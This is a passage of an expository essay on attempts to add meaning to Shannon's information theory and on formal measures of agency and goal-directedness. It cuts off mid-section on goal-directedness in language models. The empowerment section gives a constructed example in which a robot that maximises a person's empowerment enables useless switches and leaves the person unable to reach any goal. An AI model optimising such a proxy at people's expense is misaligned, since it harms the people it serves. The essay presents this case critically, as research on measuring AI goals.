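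The two theories differ most in fruitfulness. Carnap and Bar-Hillel proved dozens of theorems, but most are results about probability in new notation. They described their theory as "a certain ramification" of Carnap's inductive logic and hoped it would be useful in designing experiments and tests. Their theory had no counterpart to Shannon's coding theorems, which connect entropy with the length of signals and the speed of a channel. Engineers already cared about signal length and channel speed, and could measure both without Shannon's theory.

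One explanation is that keeping meaning in made the theory less fruitful. It clearly created difficulties that Shannon's engineer did not have. Carnap and Bar-Hillel needed to list and weight every possible state of affairs before they could measure the information in a single sentence. To extend the theory to richer languages, they had to wait for progress in inductive logic, which at the time could not even take account of the order of individuals in a row.

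But the mathematics still worked with meaning kept in. The formulas for inf and its expected value have the same form as Shannon's, and several of the theorems about them match his. Carnap and Bar-Hillel's report lacks a definite task, with a test of success, for which these quantities give the answer. The intelligence test comes closest, but they didn't say what anyone would do with Jones's score. A quarter of a bit of information might be worth paying for if an employer will hire only someone with a high score, but it is worth nothing to an employer who will hire Jones anyway.

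Kelly's gambler is some evidence that the missing task mattered more. His probabilities also concerned events in the world, but he had a definite aim, to make his money grow as fast as possible, and Kelly could prove a theorem about it. Hartley left out meaning and still got few results. These cases can't settle the matter, partly because Kelly's theorem doesn't depend on which teams the tips were about. The two explanations may also be connected, because the value of a fact depends on who receives it and what that person is trying to do, and Carnap and Bar-Hillel's theory included facts without a receiver.

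## Adding meaning to Shannon's theory afterwards

Carnap and Bar-Hillel built their theory around meaning from the start. Other researchers kept Shannon's mathematics and tried to add meaning to it. Some let the user of the theory state what matters, as an input alongside the probabilities, an approach that goes back to Shannon's own paper. Others looked for a definition of what matters that does not depend on any user.

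### Letting the user set the cost of errors

A sound wave can take infinitely many shapes, so reproducing one exactly would require infinitely many binary digits. In the last part of his 1948 paper, Shannon pointed out that in practice people want only a copy that is close enough. Someone then has to decide how close the copy must be.

Shannon represented that decision as a function, ρ(x, y), that scores how bad it is to receive y when the sender sent x. A system's quality is measured by its average score. In 1959 he developed the idea further for sources of separate symbols and called the function a distortion measure. The user might choose the squared difference between two sound waves, or the proportion of symbols that are wrong. For speech, Shannon suggested the proportion of words that the listener misinterprets. He could not write a formula for this, because it depends on the ear and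 the brain, but he believed experiments could determine it. By choosing the function, the user could therefore add back the meaning that Shannon had set aside on his first page.

For a given source and a tolerated average distortion D, Shannon defined the rate R(D) as the smallest mutual information between the original and any copy that is good enough:

R(D) = min I(X; Y), with average distortion no greater than D

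Shannon proved that a code can bring the distortion as close to D as desired if the channel's capacity is at least the rate-distortion function R(D), and that no code can do so if the capacity is lower.

For a fair coin, with distortion measured as the proportion of wrong tosses, R(D) is 1 minus the entropy of the probabilities D and 1 − D. If the user accepts 11% errors, that entropy is about 0.5 bits, so the rate is about 0.5 bits per toss. A sender who transmitted only every second toss would also use 0.5 bits per toss, but the receiver would have to guess the rest and would get 25% of all the tosses wrong.

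Encoding the tosses in blocks works better. For every three tosses, the sender can transmit one digit saying which side came up more often, and the receiver writes down three heads or three tails. Six of the eight possible sequences contain one odd toss, so the receiver again gets 25% wrong, but with only a third of a digit per toss. Hamming's seven-digit code, used in reverse, comes closer to Shannon's limit. Every seven-digit sequence is either one of the code's 16 codewords or one digit away from exactly one of them, and the sender uses four digits to identify the nearest codeword. This takes 0.57 digits per toss and gives 12.5% errors. Shannon's limit for that error rate is 0.46 digits per toss.

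The best code changes when some errors cost more than others. Suppose three pumps are each as likely to have failed as to be working, and an operator can send one binary digit about all three. The table compares the average cost of three policies:

| Policy | Every error costs 1 | A missed failure costs 10, a false alarm 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Report the state of the majority for all three | 0.75 | 4.125 |
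| Report the first pump correctly, assume the others have failed | 1 | 1 |
| Send nothing, assume all three have failed | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The majority report is as good as any one-digit code when all errors are equally bad, but it is worse than sending nothing when missed failures are ten times as bad as other errors. The probabilities are the same in both columns, so an engineer who knew only the probabilities could not choose between the codes. Shannon allowed for such cases in a footnote, noting that receiving y when x was sent need not be as bad as receiving x when y was sent.

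Shannon's theorems still hold when meaning is restored this way, because he proved them for a very wide class of distortion measures. But the theory doesn't determine which measure the user should choose. It also averages distortion, so many trivial improvements can outweigh one disaster unless the user assigns the disaster a high enough distortion. The rates are also hard to calculate. Shannon wrote that by 1948 this had been possible in "only a few very simple cases".

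### Naming the variable that matters

Someone compressing photographs of faces may know that the purpose is to identify people, but would struggle to score how badly each possible error spoils a photograph. In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) proposed that the user instead choose a second variable, such as the person's name. The method then looks for a short code for the photograph that keeps as much information as possible about that variable. In another of their examples, the signal is speech sounds and the second variable is the words spoken. As *Information theory for dimensionality reduction in dynamical systems* (2023) explains, the second variable takes the place of a distortion measure, or scoring of errors, that nobody knows in advance.

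Suppose a barometer has four equally common readings, and rain follows them on 10%, 30%, 70% and 90% of days. Transmitting the exact reading takes 2 bits and provides 0.325 bits of information about rain. With a single bit, the sender has to merge the readings into two groups:

- Merging the two lower readings and the two higher ones preserves 0.278 bits about rain, 86% of the total.
- Merging the first with the third and the second with the fourth preserves only 0.029 bits.

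Both codes are the same length and give the same amount of information about the barometer. They differ only in what they reveal about the weather. If the user cared about, say, a fault that affected every other reading, the second grouping could be better.

In general the method minimises

I(X; Z) − β I(Z; Y)

where X is the original signal, Z is the compressed version and Y is the variable that matters. The user sets β, the value of a bit about Y compared with the cost of a bit of code. If β is small enough, the best code transmits nothing. Raising it lets more through, and the results trace a curve that, according to *Intuitive dissection of the Gaussian information bottleneck method* (2025), marks the most relevant information any code of a given length can keep.

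Mutual information was at first used here only for intuitive reasons. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020) notes that this choice did not come from solving a well-posed problem in information theory, and that the connection to such a problem appeared later. In that problem, the receiver assigns a probability to each possible value of Y, and the error is −log₂ of the probability assigned to the true value. For a receiver who gives rain an 80% probability, the error is 0.32 bits if it rains and 2.32 bits if it stays dry. The bottleneck thus turned out to be a case of Shannon's fidelity criterion with this particular measure of error.

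The information bottleneck's penalty for errors is not always the right one, because choosing which variable matters does not determine how much each of its values matters. A farmer with hay drying in the field loses far more from an unexpected shower than from an unexpected dry day, but the bottleneck penalizes both mistakes equally.

### Grouping answers by meaning

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can word the same answer in many ways. "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" are different sequences of symbols, so entropy calculated over wordings treats them as two outcomes. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) wanted to measure a model's uncertainty about the answer itself. They were looking for *confabulations*, which are false answers that are also arbitrary, so the model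 may answer differently if asked again.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes how to calculate *semantic entropy*. The user asks the model the same question several times, and a program groups the answers by meaning, using natural-language inference to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The semantic entropy is Shannon's entropy calculated over the groups.

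Suppose a model answers two questions about dates of birth eight times each, wording every answer differently. It always gives the year 1931 for the first question, but gives four different years, twice each, for the second. The entropy over wordings is 3 bits in both cases. The entropy over meanings is zero for the first question and 2 bits for the second, so only the second set of answers looks like guesswork.

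Carnap and Bar-Hillel had also treated two sentences as having the same content if each implied the other, but they needed a complete list of possible states to check this. Farquhar and colleagues checked it with a program that handles ordinary English, so any mistakes the program makes will affect the entropy.

No coding theorem supports the method, so the evidence for it comes from experiments. In tests on short factual questions and longer texts, semantic entropy consistently detected errors better than measures based on the model's confidence in each token (a word or piece of a word). Declining to answer when the entropy was high also raised the accuracy of the remaining answers. The method works on different models without retraining them, and in September 2025 *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* suggested it as a safety check for medical use.

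It can't catch every error, because a model that has learned something false may repeat it consistently and score zero. *An Information–Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations*, published in February 2026, makes the broader point that entropy-based detectors can miss errors because a model can be statistically confident of an invalid explanation. Sorting answers into separate groups is also awkward when their meanings partly overlap. For example, "in 1931" implies "in the early 1930s", but not the reverse. Researchers are still working on alternatives, such as the one in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, from April 2026.

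### Information that a system needs to survive

In all these methods, someone outside the system decides what matters. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (2018), Kolchinsky and Wolpert objected that the resulting information has meaning for the scientist "rather than for the system itself". They defined semantic information as the information a physical system has about its environment that it needs to keep existing.

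An older biological approach, teleosemantics, also doesn't require an outside user. It holds that a small black spot in a frog's view means a fly because frogs that snapped at such spots in the past got fed and left more offspring. Kolchinsky and Wolpert wanted a definition that did not depend on history, so that it could also apply to a newly built organism or something that never evolved.

Their test is to scramble the link between a system and its surroundings and see whether the system lasts as well as before. They gave three examples:

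- **Rocks.** If someone swaps rocks between fields, about as many will crumble within a year as if they had stayed put.
- **Hurricanes.** A hurricane moved to a different stretch of warm ocean will be in much the same state an hour later.
- **Birds that hide food.** A bird moved to a different forest can't find its stores and is more likely to starve within the year.

Only the birds carry much information that helps them to persist. The hurricane is a useful example because, unlike a rock, it depends on a constant flow of energy, but it needs no information about where that energy is.

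To make this exact, Kolchinsky and Wolpert needed a measure of how well a system persists, which they called its *viability*. They used the negative of the entropy of the system's possible states, because very few arrangements of an organism's atoms are alive. By one estimate, the atoms of an *E. coli* bacterium have about 2⁴⁶'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible arrangements for every living one. If the entropy is high, the probability is spread over so many arrangements that the bacterium is unlikely to be alive.

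They then looked for the most information they could scramble without lowering viability. The information they had to keep is the semantic information. In their worked example, food lies in one of five places in a row, and a simulated agent starts in the middle, knowing exactly where the food is. That knowledge is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. But the agent can eat anything within one step, so it does equally well if it can't distinguish the three middle places. It needs to know only whether the food is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between, which have probabilities 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5. The entropy of those is 1.37 bits, so about 60% of what the agent knows is semantic.

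The same procedure also identifies the information's content. If an agent's internal target is the second place, its semantic content is "the food is in the second, third or fourth place", with equal probabilities. Information can also mislead, as in another version of the model where the agent moves away from the food and survives longer when its knowledge is scrambled. Unlike mutual information, the measure is not symmetrical. A bacterium that swims towards nutrients has semantic information about the water, but the water has none about the bacterium.

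Kolchinsky and Wolpert also compared the benefit of information with the work needed to acquire it. One bit takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. If a hamburger containing a million joules is in one of two places, and there is time to visit only one, the bit specifying its location gains half a million joules on average.

### Later models

In *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to a simulated forager that moves across a plane, burns fuel at a constant rate and dies when the fuel runs out. It can detect food within a distance R and collect it within a smaller distance r. The researchers added random error to the direction its sensor reported, ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 levels of error, and recorded how long the forager lived.

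Small errors made almost no difference, but past a threshold the forager began to miss its food and its expected lifetime fell sharply. The threshold depends only on the geometry. If the forager can collect food from half its detection distance, it will always reach its target as long as the sensor is off by no more than 30 degrees either way. That range is one-sixth of a full circle, so the forager needs log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, each time it detects food, and more precise directions don't help it reach the food.

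The threshold stayed in the same place when Sowinski and colleagues changed the forager's speed or gave it other search strategies, including random walks. They measured viability by expected lifetime instead of entropy, and found the same pattern when they used the median or any other percentile of lifetime. At least in this model, then, the result does not depend on which of several reasonable measures of survival is used.

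Researchers, including some of the same team, have since applied the framework to networks of coupled oscillators and to models of a planet regulated by its living things, as in *Exo-Daisy World* (2024). In *The Physics of Life*, Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025) review this work, report similar thresholds, and describe a proposed experiment with self-copying molecules in a flow reactor. So far the evidence comes mainly from simulations, in which researchers can scramble one link and hold everything else fixed.

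Bartlett and colleagues relate the framework to an earlier theorem. If a population multiplies from one generation to the next in a changing environment, its best long-run strategy is to spread its bets, as Kelly's gambler does. A signal about the coming environment then raises the best possible growth rate by an amount that depends on the mutual information between the signal and the environment. This proves that information can have biological value without any coding, but the proof holds only under Kelly's conditions, in which gains multiply.

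### Is survival the right standard?

Bartlett and colleagues, who include Kolchinsky, state that viability emerges from how a system and its environment interact and is not imposed from outside. Earlier, in 2018, Kolchinsky and Wolpert wrote that the viability function is "exogenously determined by the scientist analyzing the system". They argued that it still differs from an arbitrary goal because it applies to any physical system, and because a system has to continue existing to pursue almost any other goal over time. They also hoped that researchers might one day derive it objectively from a system's dynamics.

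The two statements are compatible up to a point. The dynamics alone determine which information affects viability, but only after someone has chosen the viability function, the boundary of the system and the period of time. For example, a honeybee that detects an intruder and stings it often dies, so the information shortens the bee's existence and may prolong the hive's. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also noted that low entropy does not guarantee that a system keeps its identity, since a rhinoceros and a human both have low entropy.

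Later applications rely more on the researcher's choices. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) points out that one version of the method requires researchers to specify which states count as viable. Synthetic cells, artificial compartments that biologists assemble from molecules, are not alive and so have no survival to measure. *A Role for Bottom-Up Synthetic Cells in the Internet of Bio-Nano Things?* therefore proposes testing whether they complete predefined tasks, such as releasing a toxin that kills cancer cells. The designers choose these tasks, so they are the kind of outside goal that Kolchinsky and Wolpert set out to avoid.

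Many things also matter to people without affecting their survival. The telegram "Father died this morning" may not change anyone's chances of survival. If so, it carries no semantic information on this definition, though its meaning is clear to the family. The physicist Carlo Rovelli, who defended a similar view in *Meaning = Information + Evolution* (2016), conceded that reading a newspaper is unlikely to improve his own or his genes' chances of survival. He suggested that other kinds of meaning can build on information with direct survival value. That may explain where meaning came from, but it does not provide a way to measure how much meaning a newspaper contains.

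In his *Princeton seminars on physics and philosophy* (2024), Rovelli added that the uses of the word "meaning" have at most a family resemblance. *Not All Structure and Dynamics Are Equal* also defends the survival-based view. It accepts that the view departs from the usual sense of "semantic information" and presents this departure as the point of the proposal. In Carnap's terms, these defenders give up similarity in the hope of fruitfulness. They have an exact measure and some clear results in models, but it is not yet known whether general laws will follow.

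### Semantic communication

Another line of research takes up what Weaver called the semantic problem and tries to build communication systems that deliver meanings instead of symbols. *Towards a Theory of Semantic Communication* (Bao, Basu and colleagues, 2011) sets out to find counterparts of Shannon's coding theorems. In one of its examples, Alice wants to know whether Charlie is free this weekend, and Bob passes on her question in different words by asking Charlie whether he is available.

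Their messages are sentences about possible states of the world, and inf measures the information in each. A message fails if the sender sends a true sentence but a false one arrives. The sender can therefore protect a message by choosing its wording carefully. On a bad telephone line, "copy machine" might turn into "coffee machine", so a speaker would do better to say "Xerox" if the listener knows the word.

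Bao and colleagues calculated exactly how many bits shared knowledge saves in one example. Two independent yes-or-no facts, A and B, have four equally likely combinations, which take 2 bits to send. If the sender and receiver both know that A is never true without B, three combinations remain, and log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits are enough. That is 21% less, but only compared with a code that ignores the shared knowledge. An engineer using Shannon's original theory would give the impossible combination a probability of zero and get the same 1.585 bits.

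Their theorem on compression is related to Shannon's in a similar way. If several sentences mean the same thing, the sender can always use the same one, so the limit on compression is the entropy of the meanings. With eight equally likely sentences, four for each of two meanings, this limit falls from 3 bits to 1. The theorem is correct, but it also follows from Shannon's fidelity criterion if distortion is 0 for a sentence with the same meaning and 1 for any other.

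The theorem about noisy channels goes further. It gives a "semantic capacity" equal to the largest achievable value of

I(X; Y) − H(W | X) + Hₛ(Y)

Here W is the state of the world, X is the sentence sent and Y is the sentence received. The first term is Shannon's mutual information. The second subtracts the ambiguity of the sender's sentence. The third adds the average inf of the received sentences, so the result can exceed the ordinary capacity of the channel. Bao and colleagues concluded that suitable codes can make semantic errors as rare as desired at any transmission rate below this limit.

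A simple case casts doubt on this. Suppose the sender reports tosses of a fair coin as "heads" or "tails", and the line changes half of the reports at random. The received reports are then unrelated to the sent ones, so the mutual information is zero. The second term is also zero, because the sentences are not ambiguous. Each received sentence still has an inf of one bit, so the formula gives a capacity of at least 1 bit per toss. Yet half of the received reports are false, and no code can correct them. The receiver could avoid falsehoods only by concluding "heads or tails", which gives no information about the toss.

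Bao and colleagues' result falls short of Shannon's noisy-channel theorem. The proof is only a sketch, and its last step appears to go wrong. At rates below the supposed limit, its expression for the probability of a semantic error approaches 1, when it should approach 0. The proof also does not show that reliable communication is impossible above the limit, which is half of what makes Shannon's theorem useful. Bao and colleagues called their model crude, confined it to simple logical sentences and reported no experiments on transmission.

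Cont has also returned to engineering. *Goal-Oriented Semantic Communication for Logical Decision Making* (2026) uses the expected value of cont to measure uncertainty, and the expected reduction in that uncertainty to measure how informative one experiment would be about another. This second measure has the same form as mutual information. But for a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes, expected cont is 1 − Σ p², the measure that failed Shannon's rule about choices in two stages. It is 0.5 for one toss of a fair coin, 0.75 for two and 0.875 for three, and it never reaches 1, while the number of binary digits needed to report the tosses grows without limit. Expected cont therefore cannot replace entropy in a coding theorem. It may still be a good way to choose which observation to send to someone making a decision.

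Whether such a system saves capacity depends on what it is compared with. Almost any code that can lose details will need less capacity than one that must reproduce every symbol. To show that the gain comes from semantics, engineers would have to compare the system with a conventional code that tolerates the same errors and uses the same shared knowledge.

### Restoring the limits on computation

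Shannon's theory and the 1952 theory both ignored the limit on how much computing an observer can do. Epiplexity, a measure of learnable structure that Finzi and colleagues proposed in 2026, takes this limit into account. It is the amount of information in the model that gives an observer with limited computing power the shortest description of some data.

A rough way to estimate how much structure a neural network learns from data is to track its loss during training. The loss is the average number of bits still needed to identify the next symbol. Suppose it is 5 bits per symbol over the first thousand symbols, 4 over the next thousand, 3.5 over the next, and 3 from then on. The excess over the final level is 2,000 + 1,000 + 500 = 3,500 bits, which is the estimate. For random digits the loss never falls, and for a single repeated letter it falls almost at once, so in both cases the estimate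 is close to zero.

The measure can capture differences that entropy does not. Reversing a text leaves its total entropy unchanged, but language models learn better from English in its normal order. Computation can also create structure for an observer with limited computing power. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules, produces recognisable objects that move and collide. A limited observer gains by learning how these objects behave, whereas one with unlimited computing power could just run the rules.

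Finzi and colleagues found that epiplexity correlates with how well models perform on data unlike their training data, so it could help developers choose what to train on. But they stress that the measure does not account for whether the structure is relevant to a particular task. A model could learn a lot of structure from records of chess games and be no better at predicting the weather.

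## Defining agency formally: what each definition leaves out

Researchers have proposed several exact definitions of agency, or of something close to it, for uses from economics to robotics. The test that justified leaving out meaning can also show how each definition treats goals, by changing only the goal and checking whether the result changes. Suppose a rescuer and an arsonist are in the same burning building with the same strength, skill and knowledge, but the rescuer wants to put the fire out and the arsonist wants it to spread. A definition that always gives both the same score leaves out what their goals are.

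### Consistent preferences

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern were working on a theory of games, which needed numbers for how much each player values each outcome. They proved that such numbers exist for anyone whose preferences among gambles meet four conditions:

- The person can compare any two gambles.
- Someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
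- If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Mixing A and B with the same chance of a third outcome does not change which of them the person prefers.

Such a person acts as if each outcome x had a *utility* U(x), and always prefers the gamble with the highest expected utility:

EU = Σ p(x) U(x)

The rescuer might give a utility of 1 to saving the building and 0 to losing it. If the rescuer is indifferent between guaranteed damage and a gamble with a 40% chance of saving the building and a 60% chance of losing it, then damage has a utility of 0.4. The arsonist's utilities could be the reverse, with 0 for a saved building, 0.6 for a damaged one and 1 for a destroyed one. Both meet all four conditions, but if they are offered an even chance of saving or losing the building instead of guaranteed damage, the rescuer accepts (0.5 against 0.4) and the arsonist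 refuses (0.5 against 0.6).

Someone who observes enough of an agent's choices can work out its utilities, apart from the zero point and the unit. But the observer has to know what the options are and which differences between them matter. Otherwise any behaviour would count as maximising utility. A falling stone, for example, maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to falling exactly as it does and 0 to everything else.

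People often defend the conditions by arguing that anyone who violates them can be exploited. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each swap and end up with the original item and less money. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an episode of the AI alignment podcast AXRP, Wentworth describes a system that avoids exploitation without having a utility function. The traders in a market together hold 100 shares each of Apple and Google, and later 150 of each. The rate at which they will now exchange one for the other depends on which traders grew richer in between. If the traders who like Apple did, Apple shares will cost more. The market therefore has no fixed ranking of what it holds, even though nobody can exploit it. The usual theorems assume that preferences don't depend on how the present state was reached.

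### Success across all environments

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) wanted a definition of machine intelligence that didn't use humans as the standard. They imagined placing an agent in every environment that a computer could simulate. Each environment pays the agent rewards that add up to at most 1. The agent's *universal intelligence* is a weighted sum of its results:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

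Here V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that simulates it. Simpler environments count for more. One with a 3-bit program has a weight of 1/8, so an expected reward of 0.8 there adds 0.1 to the sum. One with a 10-bit program can add at most about 0.001.

For an environment that rewards agents for putting out fires, there is another with the same fires that rewards agents for spreading them. Their programs differ only in how they calculate the reward, so neither environment far outweighs the other. An agent that always fights fires will do well in one and badly in the other, so to score highly, an agent has to find out what each environment rewards and pursue that. Universal intelligence therefore measures how well a system pursues the goals it receives, and leaves out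 any goal it would pursue by itself. It also leaves out how much computation the system uses, and because it depends on K, no program can calculate it exactly.

### Empowerment

Empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005, is closest to Shannon's work because it is a channel capacity. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, explain the motive by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not. Most people would say yes, even with no bottle to open, because it is good to keep one's options open. Evolution can't prepare an organism for each situation it might meet, so organisms might have some general way to recognise promising ones. Klyubin and his colleagues wanted a measure that an agent could calculate from its immediate surroundings, whatever its body or task.

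They treated the agent as the sender and its own later observations as the received signal:

Empowerment = max I(A; S)

A is the action, S is what the agent's sensors show afterwards, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. When every action has one definite result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can produce.

Suppose an agent on a square grid can move north, south, east or west, or stay where it is. It can sense its own position, and a move into a wall leaves it in place. Its empowerment depends on where it stands and how many steps ahead the calculation looks:

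| Position | Cells it can reach in one step | Empowerment | Cells it can reach in two steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the open | 5 | 2.32 bits | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Beside one wall | 4 | 2 bits | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| In a corner | 3 | 1.58 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |

These figures are the same for the rescuer and the arsonist because the formula has no term for what either of them wants. One might use the five cells to reach a fire extinguisher and the other to reach a can of petrol.

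Empowerment measures control, not movement. If the floor were so slippery that every command sent the agent to one of the five cells at random, the agent would still move but its empowerment would be zero. Control also counts only if the agent can sense the result. In one of Klyubin's experiments, the grid contained a box. When the agent could push the box and see it, empowerment was higher near the box. When it could push the box but not see it, empowerment was the same everywhere. When the box was immovable, empowerment was lower nearby because the box blocked the agent's movement.

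In a maze of 100 cells, empowerment over five steps ranged from 3.46 bits (11 reachable cells) to 5.52 bits (46 cells). Cells with high empowerment tended to be closer, on average, to all the other cells, so an agent could learn something about the whole maze by looking only five steps ahead. Salge and colleagues note that nobody knows how generally this holds. But if the agent looks so far ahead that it can reach every cell from anywhere, all positions score log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits and the measure no longer distinguishes them.

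Because the formula takes a maximum, it also leaves out the agent's actual behaviour. In the open, an agent reaches the full 2.32 bits only by choosing among the five actions at random with equal probability, which a rescuer running straight towards the fire does not do. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes this potential control from the smaller amount that remains once an agent has an objective, and the control an agent has from the control it believes it has. If the rescuer wrongly thinks that one of the four exits from a cell is locked, their actual control is 2.32 bits and their believed control is 2 bits.

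Shannon's coding theorem relies on long blocks of symbols, so it does little to justify empowerment values when someone in a burning building has only one chance to act. When each action has a definite result, empowerment still has a clear meaning as a count of options.

### When more options help nobody

An agent that maximises its own empowerment will avoid a corner even if the fire extinguisher is there. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, construct a sharper case, in which a robot tries to maximise a person's empowerment. The person has one of four goals and three steps in which to act. The robot can make one of two sets of controls work:

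- **Seven switches that affect nothing the person wants.** At each step the person can flip one switch or leave them all alone, so there are 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits.
- **The controls for the four goals.** The person can reach one of four goals at one of three times, or none at all. That makes 13 possible histories, or 3.70 bits.

The robot chooses the switches, and the person can't achieve anything.

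Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also examine a measure that does include goals, the mutual information between a person's goal and the outcome. It is zero for the useless switches and 2 bits for the working controls. But it cannot distinguish success from getting the other goal's outcome instead. Suppose a person has one of two goals and the controls achieve the right one 90% of the time. The measure is 0.9 bits. If someone rewires the controls so that pursuing each goal produces the other's outcome, the person never succeeds, but the measure is still 0.9 bits because an observer can infer the goal from the outcome equally well.

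To detect the rewiring, a measure has to include whether people achieve their goals. *Individual power*, which Heitzig and a co-author proposed earlier, combines the probabilities that a person would reach each goal on a list if they pursued it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved that high individual power guarantees a certain amount of information about the goal, and that this information can never exceed empowerment. The reverse does not hold, as the switches show. Even in 1,000 randomly generated environments with no useless options or swapped outcomes, the state with the most empowerment also revealed the most about the goal only 57.8% of the time.

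Somebody has to choose the list of goals, just as somebody has to choose a distortion measure in Shannon's theory. If the list omits what a person wants, their individual power can be high even though they can't get what they want.

### Systems that would act differently in a different world

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world in a different way. A rock that happens to fit a pipe can block it as well as a valve, but nobody thinks the rock is trying to stop the water. The definition excludes the rock because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. AI safety researchers often draw causal diagrams of AI systems and usually assume which parts make decisions, whereas Kenton and colleagues proposed identifying those parts by experiment.

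Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it meant to only 75% of the time and otherwise slides the opposite way. If it steps right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it steps left, the probability is 0.3.

Experimenters can change the situation and let the mouse learn about the change. If they usually put the cheese on the left, the mouse starts stepping left. If they instead change the ice so that the mouse usually slides the wrong way, it steps left to end up on the right. The mouse therefore responds to both the cheese and the ice. To test whether it cares about its position for its own sake, the experimenters can make getting the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. The mouse then has no reason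 to respond to the ice, so its position was only a means to the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues turned this into a procedure that labels which variables are decisions and which are the goals those decisions serve. They proved that it gives the right diagram under assumptions that few real systems meet in full. The agents must learn of every change and always choose the best available action, and the experimenters must be able to alter each mechanism separately.

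The results depend on where the experimenters draw the system's boundary. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will carry on as before, so it does not count as an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat and its design process together do count as an agent. The same applies to most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The training process would adapt to a changed world, but the finished program generally would not.

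This procedure recovers part of the goal. Both the rescuer and the arsonist would change course if the fire moved to another wing, so the diagram for each would mark the fire as what matters. But the diagram can't show whether they want more fire or less. To find that out, the experimenters would have to go back to the choices each one made.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, made this into a measure called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. It compares two predictions of a system's behaviour. One assumes that the system chooses at random. The other assumes that it pursues a given utility function with some degree of competence but is otherwise as random as possible.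 MEG is the improvement from the first prediction to the second, at whichever degree of competence fits best:

MEG = max E[log q(D) − log(1/k)]

D is the action the system takes, q(D) is the probability the goal-based prediction assigned to that action, and k is the number of possible actions.

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best goal-based prediction also gives that direction a probability of 0.8, so MEG is 0.28 bits (0.19 with the natural logarithms they use). A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 1 bit, and one that moves at random scores zero.

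A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because its behaviour is just as predictable. Likewise, if the assumed utility function rewards putting out a fire, an arsonist who always feeds the fire scores the same as a rescuer who always fights it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the user could make the score negative for any system that does worse than random, which would give the arsonist a score of −1 bit.

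MEG takes an assumed utility function as input, but the user may not know which one to assume. MEG can then search a class of utility functions, or all those that depend on certain variables, for the one that predicts behaviour best. In the mouse's case there are only three to consider, since the mouse may want the cheese, want to avoid it or not care.

This search can recover the wrong goal. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues made a grid navigation task easier by enlarging the goal area. Optimal behaviour then provided less evidence that the program was pursuing the true reward, so MEG for that reward fell. MEG stayed higher when the utility function was unknown, because the program always headed for the nearest goal squares, as if only those squares were its goal.

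MEG can also fail to distinguish means from ends. If the rescuer can affect the fire only with a hose, the rescuer will score at least as high for controlling the hose as for controlling the fire. Kenton's procedure separates means from ends by breaking the link between the hose and the fire, while MEG is calculated from behaviour with that link intact.

The choice of variables matters just as much. If the variables include the system's own actions, almost any fixed behaviour looks like the pursuit of a goal, as with the falling stone. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it produces. If the chosen variables leave out the one the system is pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low.

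### Choosing a frame of reference

Abel and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that such choices are unavoidable. They say an agent needs several properties, and an observer must make a commitment before judging whether a system has each one. Together these commitments form a *reference frame*.

One property is individuality, which requires a boundary between the system and its surroundings. Nearly every agent has several plausible boundaries, as the thermostat did. Another property is being the source of one's own actions. Two observers might describe the same system using different but reasonable causal variables and find an agent in one description but not in the other.

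The comparison with physics is helpful up to a point. A passenger walking along a train has different speeds relative to the train and to the ground, and we can convert one into the other. We cannot yet do the same for judgments made in different frames about whether a system is an agent, because Abel and colleagues leave a precise mathematical account of their frames to later work. Their argument identifies decisions that someone has to make before using any of the other definitions, but it does not supply a goal or a score.

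### Goal-directedness in language models

A model may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two with this formula:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

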